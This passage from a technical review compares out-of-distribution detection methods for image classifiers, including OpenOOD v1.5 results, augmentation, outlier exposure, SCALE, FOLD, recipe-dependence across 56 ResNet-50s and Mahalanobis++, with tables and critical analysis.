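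The most important correction was to the OOD images used for training. In 2022, these outliers shared classes with the test images, and some of them showed known classes. To build a cleaner set for the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR's classes, which left 597. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. They found no suitable outliers for ImageNet-1K itself.

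They also made sure that no image is used for both validation and testing. But the 1,763 validation images for both ImageNet benchmarks still come from OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets, so methods with tunable settings may keep part of the advantage they had in 2022.

### Augmentation on ImageNet

The table gives AUROC in percent, near-OOD first and far-OOD second, for six augmentations and two scores.

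| Training | ImageNet-200, MSP | ImageNet-200, ASH | ImageNet-1K, MSP | ImageNet-1K, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 80.99 / 88.44 | 80.65 / 93.70 | 75.78 / 85.73 | 78.21 / 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 83.17 / 90.34 | 81.56 / 94.53 | 76.60 / 85.27 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
| AugMix | 83.49 / 90.68 | 82.87 / 94.66 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
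| DeepAugment | 81.39 / 88.79 | 80.61 / 93.84 | 76.67 / 86.26 | 79.14 / 93.90 |
| PixMix | 82.15 / 90.23 | 81.36 / 95.01 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
| RegMixup | 84.13 / 90.81 | 79.38 / 92.74 | 77.04 / 86.31 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

AugMix is the only augmentation that improved every figure. With ASH, it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.16% on ImageNet-1K, the best result of any method at the time. Zhang and colleagues fairly conclude that augmentations help in many cases, but augmentation raised near-OOD AUROC over ordinary training in 11 of 12 comparisons on ImageNet-1K and only 3 of 12 on ImageNet-200.

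PixMix shows the same split. With MSP, it raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points on ImageNet-1K and lowered it by 1.2 on ImageNet-200. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since MSP's standard deviation over three ordinary runs was only 0.06 points. With ASH, the pattern reversed for far-OOD AUROC, which rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet-200, to the best far-OOD result there, and fell by 3.6 on ImageNet-1K.

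Differences in training may explain part of the split. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each augmentation. On ImageNet-1K, according to OpenOOD's project page, they used official networks for augmentations such as AugMix and PixMix, whose inventors had chosen their own training schedules. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 180 epochs for the AugMix network and 90 for the ordinary one.

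The accuracy results fit this explanation. PixMix raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet-1K but lowered it by 0.6 points on ImageNet-200, where it had no extra training time. The two benchmarks also differ in network size and number of classes, so the training schedule may not fully explain the difference. ImageNet-200 is still the better-controlled comparison, and most augmentations made near-OOD detection worse on it.

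The table omits Mixup and CutMix, the other two "simple preprocessing methods" of 2022. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models* (2025) reports separate tests of each, and both made OOD detection worse. A poor baseline is unlikely to be the reason, because ordinary training in that study, averaged over three runs, gave results similar to those in version 1.5.

The main paper, *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection*, lists StyleAugment, RandAugment and AugMix as effective for both accuracy and OOD detection. The version 1.5 figures don't support this for StyleAugment, which lowered near-OOD AUROC in three of the four columns above and reduced accuracy by 3.0 points on ImageNet-200 and 1.5 on ImageNet-1K.

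### Two gains and a combined gain

The record of 82.16% came from changing both the training and the score. Arranging the four ImageNet-1K near-OOD results in a two-by-two table helps show how much each change contributed.

| | MSP | ASH | Gain from ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.02 | 78.17 | 2.15 |
| AugMix | 77.49 | 82.16 | 4.67 |
| Gain from AugMix | 1.47 | 3.99 | |

The separate gains of 1.47 and 2.15 points add up to 3.62, but using both methods gains 6.14, so combining them adds another 2.52.

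Those 2.52 points can't be credited to either method alone. A paper about AugMix could report a gain of 3.99 points by using ASH throughout, and a paper about ASH could report 4.67 by using AugMix throughout. Both figures would be correct, but their sum of 8.66 points would count the 2.52 points twice.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effects of augmentations and scores as complementary and say that strong scores amplify the benefit of augmentation. That is clearly true of AugMix on ImageNet-1K, but the same calculation gives much smaller or negative extra gains for the other augmentations. With ASH, the extra gain is 1.06 points for RandAugment, about 0.3 each for DeepAugment and StyleAugment, −0.09 for PixMix and −0.74 for RegMixup. On ImageNet-200 with the AugMix classifier, ASH is worse than MSP at near-OOD detection, at 82.87% against 83.49%.

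The record combination is a real improvement, but only on one benchmark and with one network, so it doesn't show that augmentation and elaborate scores generally reinforce each other. The combination also isn't especially elaborate, although someone with a finished classifier would have to retrain the classifier to use it.

### Outlier data

Between the two versions of OpenOOD, Outlier Exposure's AUROC on near-OOD images rose from 76.4% to 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 88.3% for CIFAR-100. The accuracy of its CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 51.4% to 76.8%, close to the 77.3% from ordinary training.

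The most likely reason is that the cleaner outliers no longer show known classes. Bug fixes may also have contributed. MCD, another method that trains on outliers, rose from 25.7% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, which suggests that better images were not the only cause.

The next table compares Outlier Exposure with MSP and with the best method that trains on no images from outside the known classes.

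| Test | MSP | Outlier Exposure | Best without outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0 | 94.8 | rotation prediction, 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7 | 96.0 | LogitNorm, 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3 | 88.3 | maximum logit, 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8 | 81.4 | rotation prediction, 88.4 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3 | 84.8 | RegMixup with MSP, 84.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1 | 89.0 | AugMix with ASH, 94.7 |

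Outlier Exposure wins all three near-OOD tests but loses all three far-OOD tests, even though far-OOD images are supposed to be easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that outlier data help mainly when the test images resemble the outliers. The CIFAR outliers come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, and look much like its images even though the classes differ. The far-OOD images, such as house numbers and woven cloth, don't resemble the outliers.

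The CIFAR-100 near-OOD result needs careful interpretation because it averages the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. An average of 88.3% could mean about 88% on both, or nearly 100% on Tiny ImageNet and only 77% on CIFAR-10. In the second case, the classifier would have learned to recognise images from one source, with little benefit for other unfamiliar objects.

ImageNet-200 has a similar problem, because its outliers and SSB-hard, one of its near-OOD test sets, both come from the larger ImageNet collection. Even with that help, Outlier Exposure gained only 1.5 points over MSP on near-OOD images and lost 1.1 on far-OOD ones. The more elaborate UDG, the best of the outlier methods in 2022, reached only 74.3% on near-OOD images, and its classifier's accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training.

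The 2022 conclusion that outlier data seemed unnecessary was partly due to bad outliers. Good outliers help a great deal when a user knows roughly what the unfamiliar images will look like. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether outliers would still help if they differed more from the test images, which is the more common situation outside a benchmark.

### Post-hoc methods against special training

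Version 1.5 also tests training methods on ImageNet, which the 2022 benchmark did not. The table below leaves out augmentations and outlier data.

| Test | MSP | Best post-hoc | Best special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0 | KNN, 90.6 | rotation prediction, 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7 | ViM, 93.5 | LogitNorm, 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3 | maximum logit, 81.1 | VOS, 80.9 |
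| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8 | RMDS, 82.9 | rotation prediction, 88.4 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3 | temperature scaling, 83.7 | LogitNorm, 82.7 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1 | ASH, 93.9 | NPOS, 94.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 76.0 | ASH, 78.2 | rotation prediction, 76.5 |
| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 85.2 | ASH, 95.7 | CIDER, 92.2 |

Methods that use special training and post-hoc methods each lead on four tests. Special training wins clearly on CIFAR-10, where rotation prediction and LogitNorm beat the best post-hoc scores by two to three points, while post-hoc methods win clearly on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as an advantage for training methods on small datasets and for post-hoc methods on large ones.

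That summary only partly holds for CIFAR-100. Rotation prediction was the best method on far-OOD images, but on near-OOD images it scored 76.4%, almost four points below MSP. LogitNorm also scored below MSP on near-OOD images. Both methods had beaten MSP by more than four points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and the only obvious difference between the two tests is that CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10.

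The ImageNet-1K result is also weaker evidence against special training than it looks. VOS, NPOS and CSI are missing because Zhang and colleagues did not have enough computing power to run them, and several of the other methods were fine-tuned for only 30 epochs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods may need larger networks or longer training. The benchmark does show that a method that works on CIFAR-10 can't be assumed to work on ImageNet-1K without testing.

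The winning training methods range in complexity from LogitNorm, which makes a small change to the loss, to NPOS, which uses artificial outliers. Despite its complexity, NPOS beat ASH by only 0.6 points on ImageNet-200 far-OOD. Rotation prediction was among the slower methods at test time in Zhang and colleagues' timings. ASH was also slow, but this may be due more to the code than the method, since later work combined ASH with another score and ran at about the speed of an ordinary classifier.

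### No single winner

Zhang and colleagues report that there is "no single winner" across datasets. In the most extreme case, ASH was the best post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K but scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, almost 13 points below MSP. KNN had the best post-hoc result on CIFAR-10 near-OOD but scored 71.1% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD, about five points below MSP.

KNN fell despite having won the ImageNet near-OOD test in 2022. The classifier was a ResNet-50 both times, but the test images were different. One of the 2022 near-OOD sets was ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a ResNet-50 with MSP fails on them. That selection necessarily makes other methods look better relative to MSP. Version 1.5 replaced the whole near-OOD group, and the best post-hoc method's lead over MSP shrank from 11.5 points to 2.2.

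More generally, most post-hoc methods don't improve on MSP in near-OOD detection. Across the four training sets, the other methods beat it in only 15 of 75 near-OOD comparisons. On ImageNet-200, 18 of the 19 lost to it. The methods did much better on far-OOD images, where they beat MSP in 41 of 75 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also found that progress on ImageNet-1K had been slower for near-OOD than for far-OOD detection, perhaps because researchers had designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD images.

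Temperature scaling, which is about as simple as MSP, was the only post-hoc method to beat MSP on all eight tests. Its near-OOD gains were small, ranging from 0.06 points on CIFAR-10, well within the variation between runs, to 1.1 points on ImageNet-1K. It had also beaten MSP on all four CIFAR tests in 2022. For someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar images will be, a small but consistent gain may be more useful than a large gain on one benchmark.

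### SCALE and ISH

The next record on ImageNet-1K came from simplifying ASH. Nobody had a good explanation of why its mix of pruning and multiplication worked. Xu and colleagues tested the two steps separately and found that the multiplication improves detection while the pruning harms it. Their method, SCALE, therefore multiplies all the activations and removes none:

a′ = a · exp(r), where r = Q / Q_p

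Here a is the list of activations, Q is their sum, and Q_p is the sum of those above a chosen percentile p. The energy score then uses the logits computed from a′.

Suppose a frog has activations 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and an apple has 5, 3, 0 and 0. Both sets add up to 8, so the total alone doesn't distinguish the apple from the frog. If p is 50%, the two largest activations count as high. For the frog, these add up to 5.5, so r = 8/5.5 ≈ 1.45 and the scaling factor is about 4.3. For the apple, they add up to 8, so r = 1 and the factor is about 2.7. After scaling, the totals are about 34 for the frog and 22 for the apple. A larger total tends to mean larger logits and a more familiar-looking image.

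The pruning in ASH counteracts this by removing 2.5 from the frog's total and nothing from the apple's. With both steps, the totals are about 24 and 22, and most of the separation is gone.

The example works because the frog's activations are more evenly spread. Xu and colleagues prove that this should be typical of ID images if activations follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero, and if the mean is larger relative to the standard deviation for ID images than for OOD images. They support the Gaussian assumption with a statistical test whose average p-values were above 0.05 on all six datasets, but this means only that the test usually failed to reject the assumption. The direct comparison of scaling and pruning is more convincing than the proof.

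On ImageNet-1K, SCALE reached 81.4% on near-OOD images and 96.5% on far-OOD images. The ASH-S version of ASH reached 79.6% and 96.5%, so nearly all of the improvement was in near-OOD detection. ASH-S also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 75.5%, while SCALE left it unchanged because multiplying all the activations by the same number changes the size of the logits but normally not their order.

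Xu and colleagues then used the same idea in training. Their method, ISH (intermediate tensor shaping), fine-tunes an ordinary classifier for ten epochs. The classifier makes its predictions as usual, but training updates the last layer's weights using activations multiplied by exp(r), so images with a large r, which look most typical of the known classes, influence those weights more. ISH needs no outliers and no change to the architecture.

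All the classifiers in the next table use SCALE as the score.

| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 90 epochs | 81.36 | 96.53 | 76.13 |
| Ordinary, 10 more epochs | 82.67 | 96.24 | 76.84 |
| RegMixup, 30 more epochs | 80.85 | 95.94 | 76.88 |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 83.55 | 95.99 | 77.64 |
| ISH, 10 more epochs | 84.01 | 96.79 | 76.74 |

ISH beat the earlier record, AugMix with ASH, by 1.85 points on near-OOD images and 0.74 on far-OOD ones. But replacing ASH with SCALE on an AugMix classifier would have gained 1.39 of those 1.85 points. Ten more epochs of ordinary training raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.31 points, about half of ISH's total gain over the original network. Xu and colleagues also used a smaller weight decay with ISH because it improved detection, so the change to the gradients may not explain all of the remaining 1.34 points.

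The ten extra epochs of ordinary training also cast some doubt on AugMix's advantage. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, twice as many as the original network, and led it by 2.19 points on near-OOD detection. The ten extra epochs closed more than half of that gap. They are not equivalent to training for 180 epochs from the start, so a fair test of AugMix would need an ordinary classifier trained for that long.

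Replacing ASH with SCALE in the earlier two-by-two comparison shrinks the extra gain from combining the score with AugMix. AugMix alone still adds 1.47 points to MSP, SCALE alone adds 5.34, and together they add 7.53. That is only 0.72 points more than the sum of their separate gains, compared with 2.52 for ASH, even though SCALE is the stronger score.

SCALE, a multiplication that anyone can apply to a trained classifier, accounts for 5.34 of the eight points between MSP on the original network and ISH with SCALE. It is a simple method that beats more elaborate ones on this benchmark. In the same comparison, LogitNorm with MSP reached 74.6% on near-OOD images, and CIDER with KNN reached 69.0%.

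These results are for ImageNet-1K only. Xu and colleagues also tested SCALE on CIFAR, but with a different network and six OOD sets that are mostly far-OOD by OpenOOD's standards. ASH-S averaged 96.6% in their CIFAR-10 test, while ASH scored 75.3% on near-OOD and 78.5% on far-OOD in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests. SCALE's 97.3% in their test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD.

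### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much later work has kept to the post-hoc approach, and SCALE has become a standard comparison. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses SCALE's 81.36% and 96.53% as reference figures for ResNet-50. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares another scaling method with SCALE and two versions of a successor, AdaSCALE, on ten ImageNet networks. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) covers all four training sets, which better tests whether a method works only on ImageNet.

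Some of these papers average over all the OOD test sets, which has made the near-OOD record harder to follow. ImageNet-1K has two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets, so 60% of the average comes from the easier far-OOD images. For CIFAR the share is two thirds. A method can therefore rise in the ranking without improving at near-OOD detection.

Dataset labels can also mislead readers. *RankOOD* (2025), which introduces a method based on class rankings, reports the best near-OOD performance with Tiny ImageNet as the training set. But its MSP baseline of 90.13%, with a standard deviation of 0.09, exactly matches Zhang and colleagues' far-OOD result for ImageNet-200, so the training set was probably ImageNet-200.

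*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) offers the most informative recent comparison because it tests its method, FOLD, on all four training sets and examines the method's components separately. FOLD is based on the observation that the loss curves more sharply around OOD images than around ID images. On CIFAR-10, one measure of this curvature was about 200 for ID images, 1,200 for near-OOD images and 3,400 for far-OOD images.

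Measuring the curvature of a whole network is slow, so FOLD measures it only with respect to the penultimate-layer features h. It first shrinks them to h/‖h‖^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The score then works out to

FOLD score = Σ_k p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖²

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, w_k is the last layer's list of weights for that class, and w̄ is the average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities. If the classifier gives one class all the probability, the score is zero. If it divides the probability equally between dogs and cats, whose weights are probably similar, the score is moderate. An equal split between dogs and trucks gives a higher score. FOLD is thus a measure of uncertainty, like MSP, that also takes into account how different the competing classes are.

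The next table gives AUROC averaged over all the OOD sets for each training set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| KNN | 92.2 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 86.2 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 86.3 |
| ASH | 77.4 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 83.8 |
| FOLD | 92.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 92.3 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
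| FOLD, automatic α | 92.5 | 79.8 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

FOLD avoids the large failures of ASH on CIFAR-10 and KNN on ImageNet-1K, and it has the best average when combined with ReAct. This is the closest thing here to a single winner. But the advantage depends on α, whose best value is near 1 for CIFAR and about 0.2 for ImageNet. Park and colleagues also devised a way to choose α automatically. It hides the correct class's logit in ID images and treats the results as artificial OOD images. With that procedure, FOLD's average falls to the level of KNN and ReAct. (The comparison is a little hard on FOLD, since the settings of KNN and ReAct in version 1.5 came from real OOD validation images.)

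Most of FOLD's gain over MSP also comes from shrinking the features, a step that works with other scores. When Park and colleagues applied it to MSP, AUROC rose from 89.8% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.4% to 88.3% on ImageNet-200, within half a percentage point of FOLD on both. With the curvature measure alone, FOLD scored 89.7% and 87.8%, about the same as ordinary MSP.

SCALE is missing from Park and colleagues' main comparison. Its published near-OOD and far-OOD results imply an average of 90.5% over the five ImageNet-1K test sets, 2.4 points higher than FOLD with ReAct and 1.8 higher than ASH.

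## Does the ranking depend on the classifier underneath?

Most of the ImageNet-1K results so far come from a single network, the ResNet-50 distributed with the torchvision software library, which is about 76% accurate. A detector may score well on it only because it suits that network. Recent studies have run the same detectors on dozens of other classifiers, and the rankings changed a great deal. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the worst detectors on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD, is among the better ones on many large pretrained networks. ASH, the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD, usually does worse than MSP on those networks.

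### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers. The classifiers were all trained on ImageNet-1K images and differ only in their training recipe (augmentation, loss, schedule and regularisation). None of the recipes was tuned for OOD detection.

Besides the original recipe, the collection has 22 recipes based on augmentation and 15 based on adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes computed to mislead it. Ten are modern recipes that combine many techniques to maximize accuracy. Seven use contrastive or self-supervised learning and then train the last layer on the class labels. The last recipe leaves some random filters unchanged during training.

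Five of the eight OOD test sets are the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues added handwritten digits and greyscale clothing as "extreme" OOD images, and a "synthetic" set of very simple artificial images. They also used validation images to retune each detector's settings for every classifier, so when a detector fails on some recipe, the cause is not simply that its settings were chosen for another one.

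The design's main weakness is that each recipe has only one trained network, so a half-point difference between two recipes could be due to chance.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Many researchers expect a more accurate classifier to be better at OOD detection too. The idea goes back to a 2022 paper by Vaze and colleagues, *Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?*. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the paper found that accuracy on known classes correlated significantly with the recognition of unknown ones. If this held in general, every improvement in classification would also improve detection.

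Krumpl and colleagues averaged each classifier's AUROC over all the detectors and test sets. This average tends to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original network, and then falls slightly. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if accuracy and AUROC put the classifiers in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.38 up to 76.2% accuracy, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall.

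The rising part comes mostly from classifiers trained on adversarial images. This training lowers both accuracy and detection when the adversarial changes to the images are large. The most extreme of these classifiers has an accuracy of 54.6% and an average AUROC of 70.6%. Few people would choose such a classifier for ordinary use, so the part above 76% accuracy matters more in practice.

The correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, but AUROC still differs greatly between recipes. The table gives AUROC for some of them, averaged over the 21 detectors and eight OOD sets.

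| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 88.14 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 87.29 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

The plain classifier here is the one from the adversarial series trained with changes of size zero. TorchVision 2 is a newer recipe from the torchvision library that includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. It produces the most accurate of the 56 classifiers and one of the worst for detection. The ten modern recipes have an average AUROC of 81.7%, and none reaches the AUROC of plain training.

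Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to AUROC when the training recipes vary this much. Classifiers trained with AugMix and with supervised contrastive learning differ by 0.3 points in accuracy but by almost 11 in AUROC. Accuracy can still track AUROC in a narrower group, as it nearly did for MSP on OpenOOD's seven ImageNet-200 classifiers.

Accuracy should matter for MSP in particular, because a classifier often has low confidence on the ID images it gets wrong. MSP therefore tends to flag them along with the OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by comparing OOD images with correctly classified and misclassified ID images separately.

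| Score | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| Gram | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

MSP does slightly better than the other two on images the classifier gets right, and much worse on those it gets wrong. Gram does equally well on both. But MSP does better in the last column, which matters to anyone who wants to catch the classifier's ordinary mistakes as well as unknown objects. MSP gives useful warnings of those mistakes, while Gram's 50% is no better than guessing.

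### Did augmentation help?

Plain training, at 88.90%, beats 19 of the 22 augmentation recipes. The exceptions are AugMix (89.72%), a recipe that pushes the classifier to rely on texture (89.03%), and AutoAugment (89.54%), which searches automatically for a good combination of image operations. Even these gains are uncertain because there is only one network per recipe.

None of the three "simple preprocessing methods" of 2022 improved AUROC on average, although all three made the classifier more accurate. PixMix lowered AUROC by 0.8 points with 90 epochs of training and by 1.6 with 180, Mixup lowered it by 4.8, and CutMix by 9.3. RegMixup lowered it by only 0.8 points, which fits Pinto and colleagues' argument that Mixup does harm because the classifier never trains on unblended images.

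These averages include many detectors that a user would never choose, and a specific combination can still work well, as AugMix with ASH does in OpenOOD. But the averages make it hard to recommend augmentation to someone who hasn't chosen a detector.

The two PixMix classifiers make it a little less likely that AugMix owes its good results to its long, 180-epoch training schedule alone. The PixMix classifier trained for twice as many epochs had higher accuracy but worse detection, so extra training doesn't always improve detection. However, ten more epochs of ordinary training did improve SCALE's near-OOD detection in Xu and colleagues' tests.

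A companion recipe that pushes the classifier towards shape reached 88.26%, slightly less than the texture version. The difference is small, but the shape version should have scored higher if augmentation helps by steering classifiers away from superficial features.

### Detector, classifier or pairing

The 56 classifiers, 21 detectors and four categories of OOD images produce thousands of AUROC values. To find out why these values differ, Krumpl and colleagues used analysis of variance, which divides the total variation around the overall average among possible causes.

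Scores may differ because some detectors are better everywhere, because some classifiers are easier to work with, or because certain detectors suit certain classifiers, which is called an interaction. Suppose detector A scores 90% on one classifier and 80% on another, while detector B scores 80% and 90%. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both classifiers. All of the variation comes from the pairing, so ranking the two detectors by their averages would be meaningless.

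| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Classifier and detector together | 21.05 |
| Classifier | 9.69 |
| Classifier, detector and category together | 8.66 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Detector and category together | 5.30 |
| Classifier and category together | 3.39 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The choice of detector alone explains only 7% of the variance, while its pairing with the classifier explains 21%. A ranking from one classifier is therefore a rather poor predictor of the ranking on another.

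With 1,176 possible pairings, some of that 21% would appear even if no detector were better suited to one classifier than to another. The published test statistics imply that chance would account for only about 2.5 percentage points. But chance here means differences between test sets of the same category. If a network's training went unusually well or badly by luck, that would count as part of the classifier.

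The shares also depend on which datasets and classifiers the study included. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which almost every detector does poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third. A collection with fewer adversarially trained classifiers would also give different figures, so the 21% isn't a fixed property of OOD detection.

### Which detectors hold up?

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each of the 56 classifiers by average AUROC, with 1 being the best. A detector's mean rank is the average of its 56 ranks. If all the detectors were equally good, each would have a mean rank of about 11.

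The Friedman test checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would allow. For N classifiers and k detectors with mean ranks R₁ to R_k, it computes

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] · Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

If the detectors were equally good, the value would be about k − 1, or 20. It was 468, so the detectors clearly differ. The maximum, N(k − 1) = 1,120, would require every classifier to produce the same ranking. The result is 42% of that maximum, which indicates moderate agreement.

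SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), so about four other detectors beat it on a typical classifier. Gram came second at 6.54, with a narrower interval. NNGuide, ASH and fDBD also did well. NNGuide combines the classifier's output with a nearest-neighbour comparison, and fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. MSP and temperature scaling ranked low.

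Gram's second place is surprising, because it scored well below MSP on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD. The difference may come from the code, since Krumpl and colleagues used a version of Gram that follows the original method more closely and draws on intermediate layers of the network. Gram may also have ranked higher because they tested on digits and artificial images, where it was especially consistent.

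The low rank of MSP is good evidence for more elaborate scores because it is based on 56 classifiers and doesn't depend on a single lucky combination. Yet SCALE, ASH and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results on the original ResNet-50 recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods fit the particular characteristics of that network, on which their inventors probably developed and tested them. If so, published results on the original network overstate how well the methods would do on others.

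Gram and fDBD lost less, with average drops of 1.7 and 2.2 points from the original network. But more complex detectors weren't always steadier. GEN and KL-Matching are both simpler than Gram. GEN, which uses only the predicted probabilities, hardly declined at the highest accuracies, and KL-Matching, which is also based on probabilities, didn't decline at all.

### What Mixup and CutMix do to the scores

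Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four of the classifiers to see why modern training recipes harm detection. Compared with the original network, the Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 classifiers have shorter feature vectors that vary less from image to image. The effect is by far strongest for TorchVision 2, where the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times larger than in the original network.

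This compression can be harmless for classification, which only requires the correct logit to be the highest, but it can hurt detection, which compares the scores of different images. The highest logits of ImageNet images are fairly well separated from those of iNaturalist's plants and animals under the original recipe, but the two overlap more and more under the other three recipes. The table gives FPR@95 on iNaturalist, where lower is better.

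| Training recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

Krumpl and colleagues found that modern training recipes change the activation pattern that ReAct's cap relies on, and ReAct gets worse from row to row. The maximum logit gets worse too, and ReAct still beats it by 17 points on the Mixup classifier and by 12 on the CutMix classifier, about the same as its 14-point lead on the original network. ReAct loses to the maximum logit only on TorchVision 2.

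The scores also vary far more between classifiers than between the two detectors. The maximum logit on the original classifier performs much better than ReAct on any of the other three.

### Vision transformers

ResNets are convolutional networks, which build up a description of an image from small neighbouring regions. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and pass information between all of them. Because vision transformers are usually more accurate than a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues expected them to detect OOD images better too.

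Zhang and colleagues compared the standard ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, whose ImageNet-1K accuracies are 81.1% and 81.6%. The transformers had no clear advantage. ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on the ResNet, did much worse on both transformers. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, worked better on the transformers than on the ResNet. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc methods suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on such networks.

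Krumpl and colleagues also ran a small check on four ViT-B/16 classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K. These were also more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. KNN, RMDS and Gram still performed fairly well, while the performance of methods that reshape activations fell sharply.

Pretraining on more data changes the results. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP, trained on images and their captions, and DINOv2, trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They used CLIP without further training, by matching each image with the names of the ImageNet classes. For DINOv2, they froze the network and trained only a new last layer. All the networks were of similar size, and they used only MSP and the maximum logit as scores.

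DINOv2 beat the ordinary transformer in every OOD test and in accuracy. CLIP did much better than the ordinary transformer on far-OOD images, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. A better network can therefore produce large gains even with the simplest scores.

However, "OOD" here means outside the classifier's 1,000 classes, and a network pretrained on a huge image collection has probably seen many of the supposedly unknown objects. Krumpl and colleagues therefore studied only networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Earlier exposure is no problem for a user who only wants to know whether an image belongs to one of the classes, but it matters more when predicting how a system will react to something completely new.

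### Mahalanobis++

A small correction can make the Mahalanobis distance, an old score, work on new networks. In OpenOOD's ResNet-50 results, its near-OOD AUROC was 55.4%, barely above guessing. It had done very well on some transformers but failed on others that classify equally well. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of this inconsistency to the length of the feature vectors.

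If the features followed the Gaussian distributions that the method assumes, their lengths would vary little within a class. Müller and Hein found that in the networks where the method fails, the lengths vary widely within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors then tend to get small distances whether or not they are familiar.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with averages at (1, 0) and (0, 10). The second class varies a lot, so the shared standard deviation is 3 in both directions. An OOD image has features (0.7, 0.7). Its squared distance to the first class, scaled by the standard deviation, is (0.3² + 0.7²)/3², or about 0.06. A typical ID image would have a squared distance of about 2, so the OOD image looks very much like ID data by this measure.

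The correction is to divide every feature vector by its own length before computing anything:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

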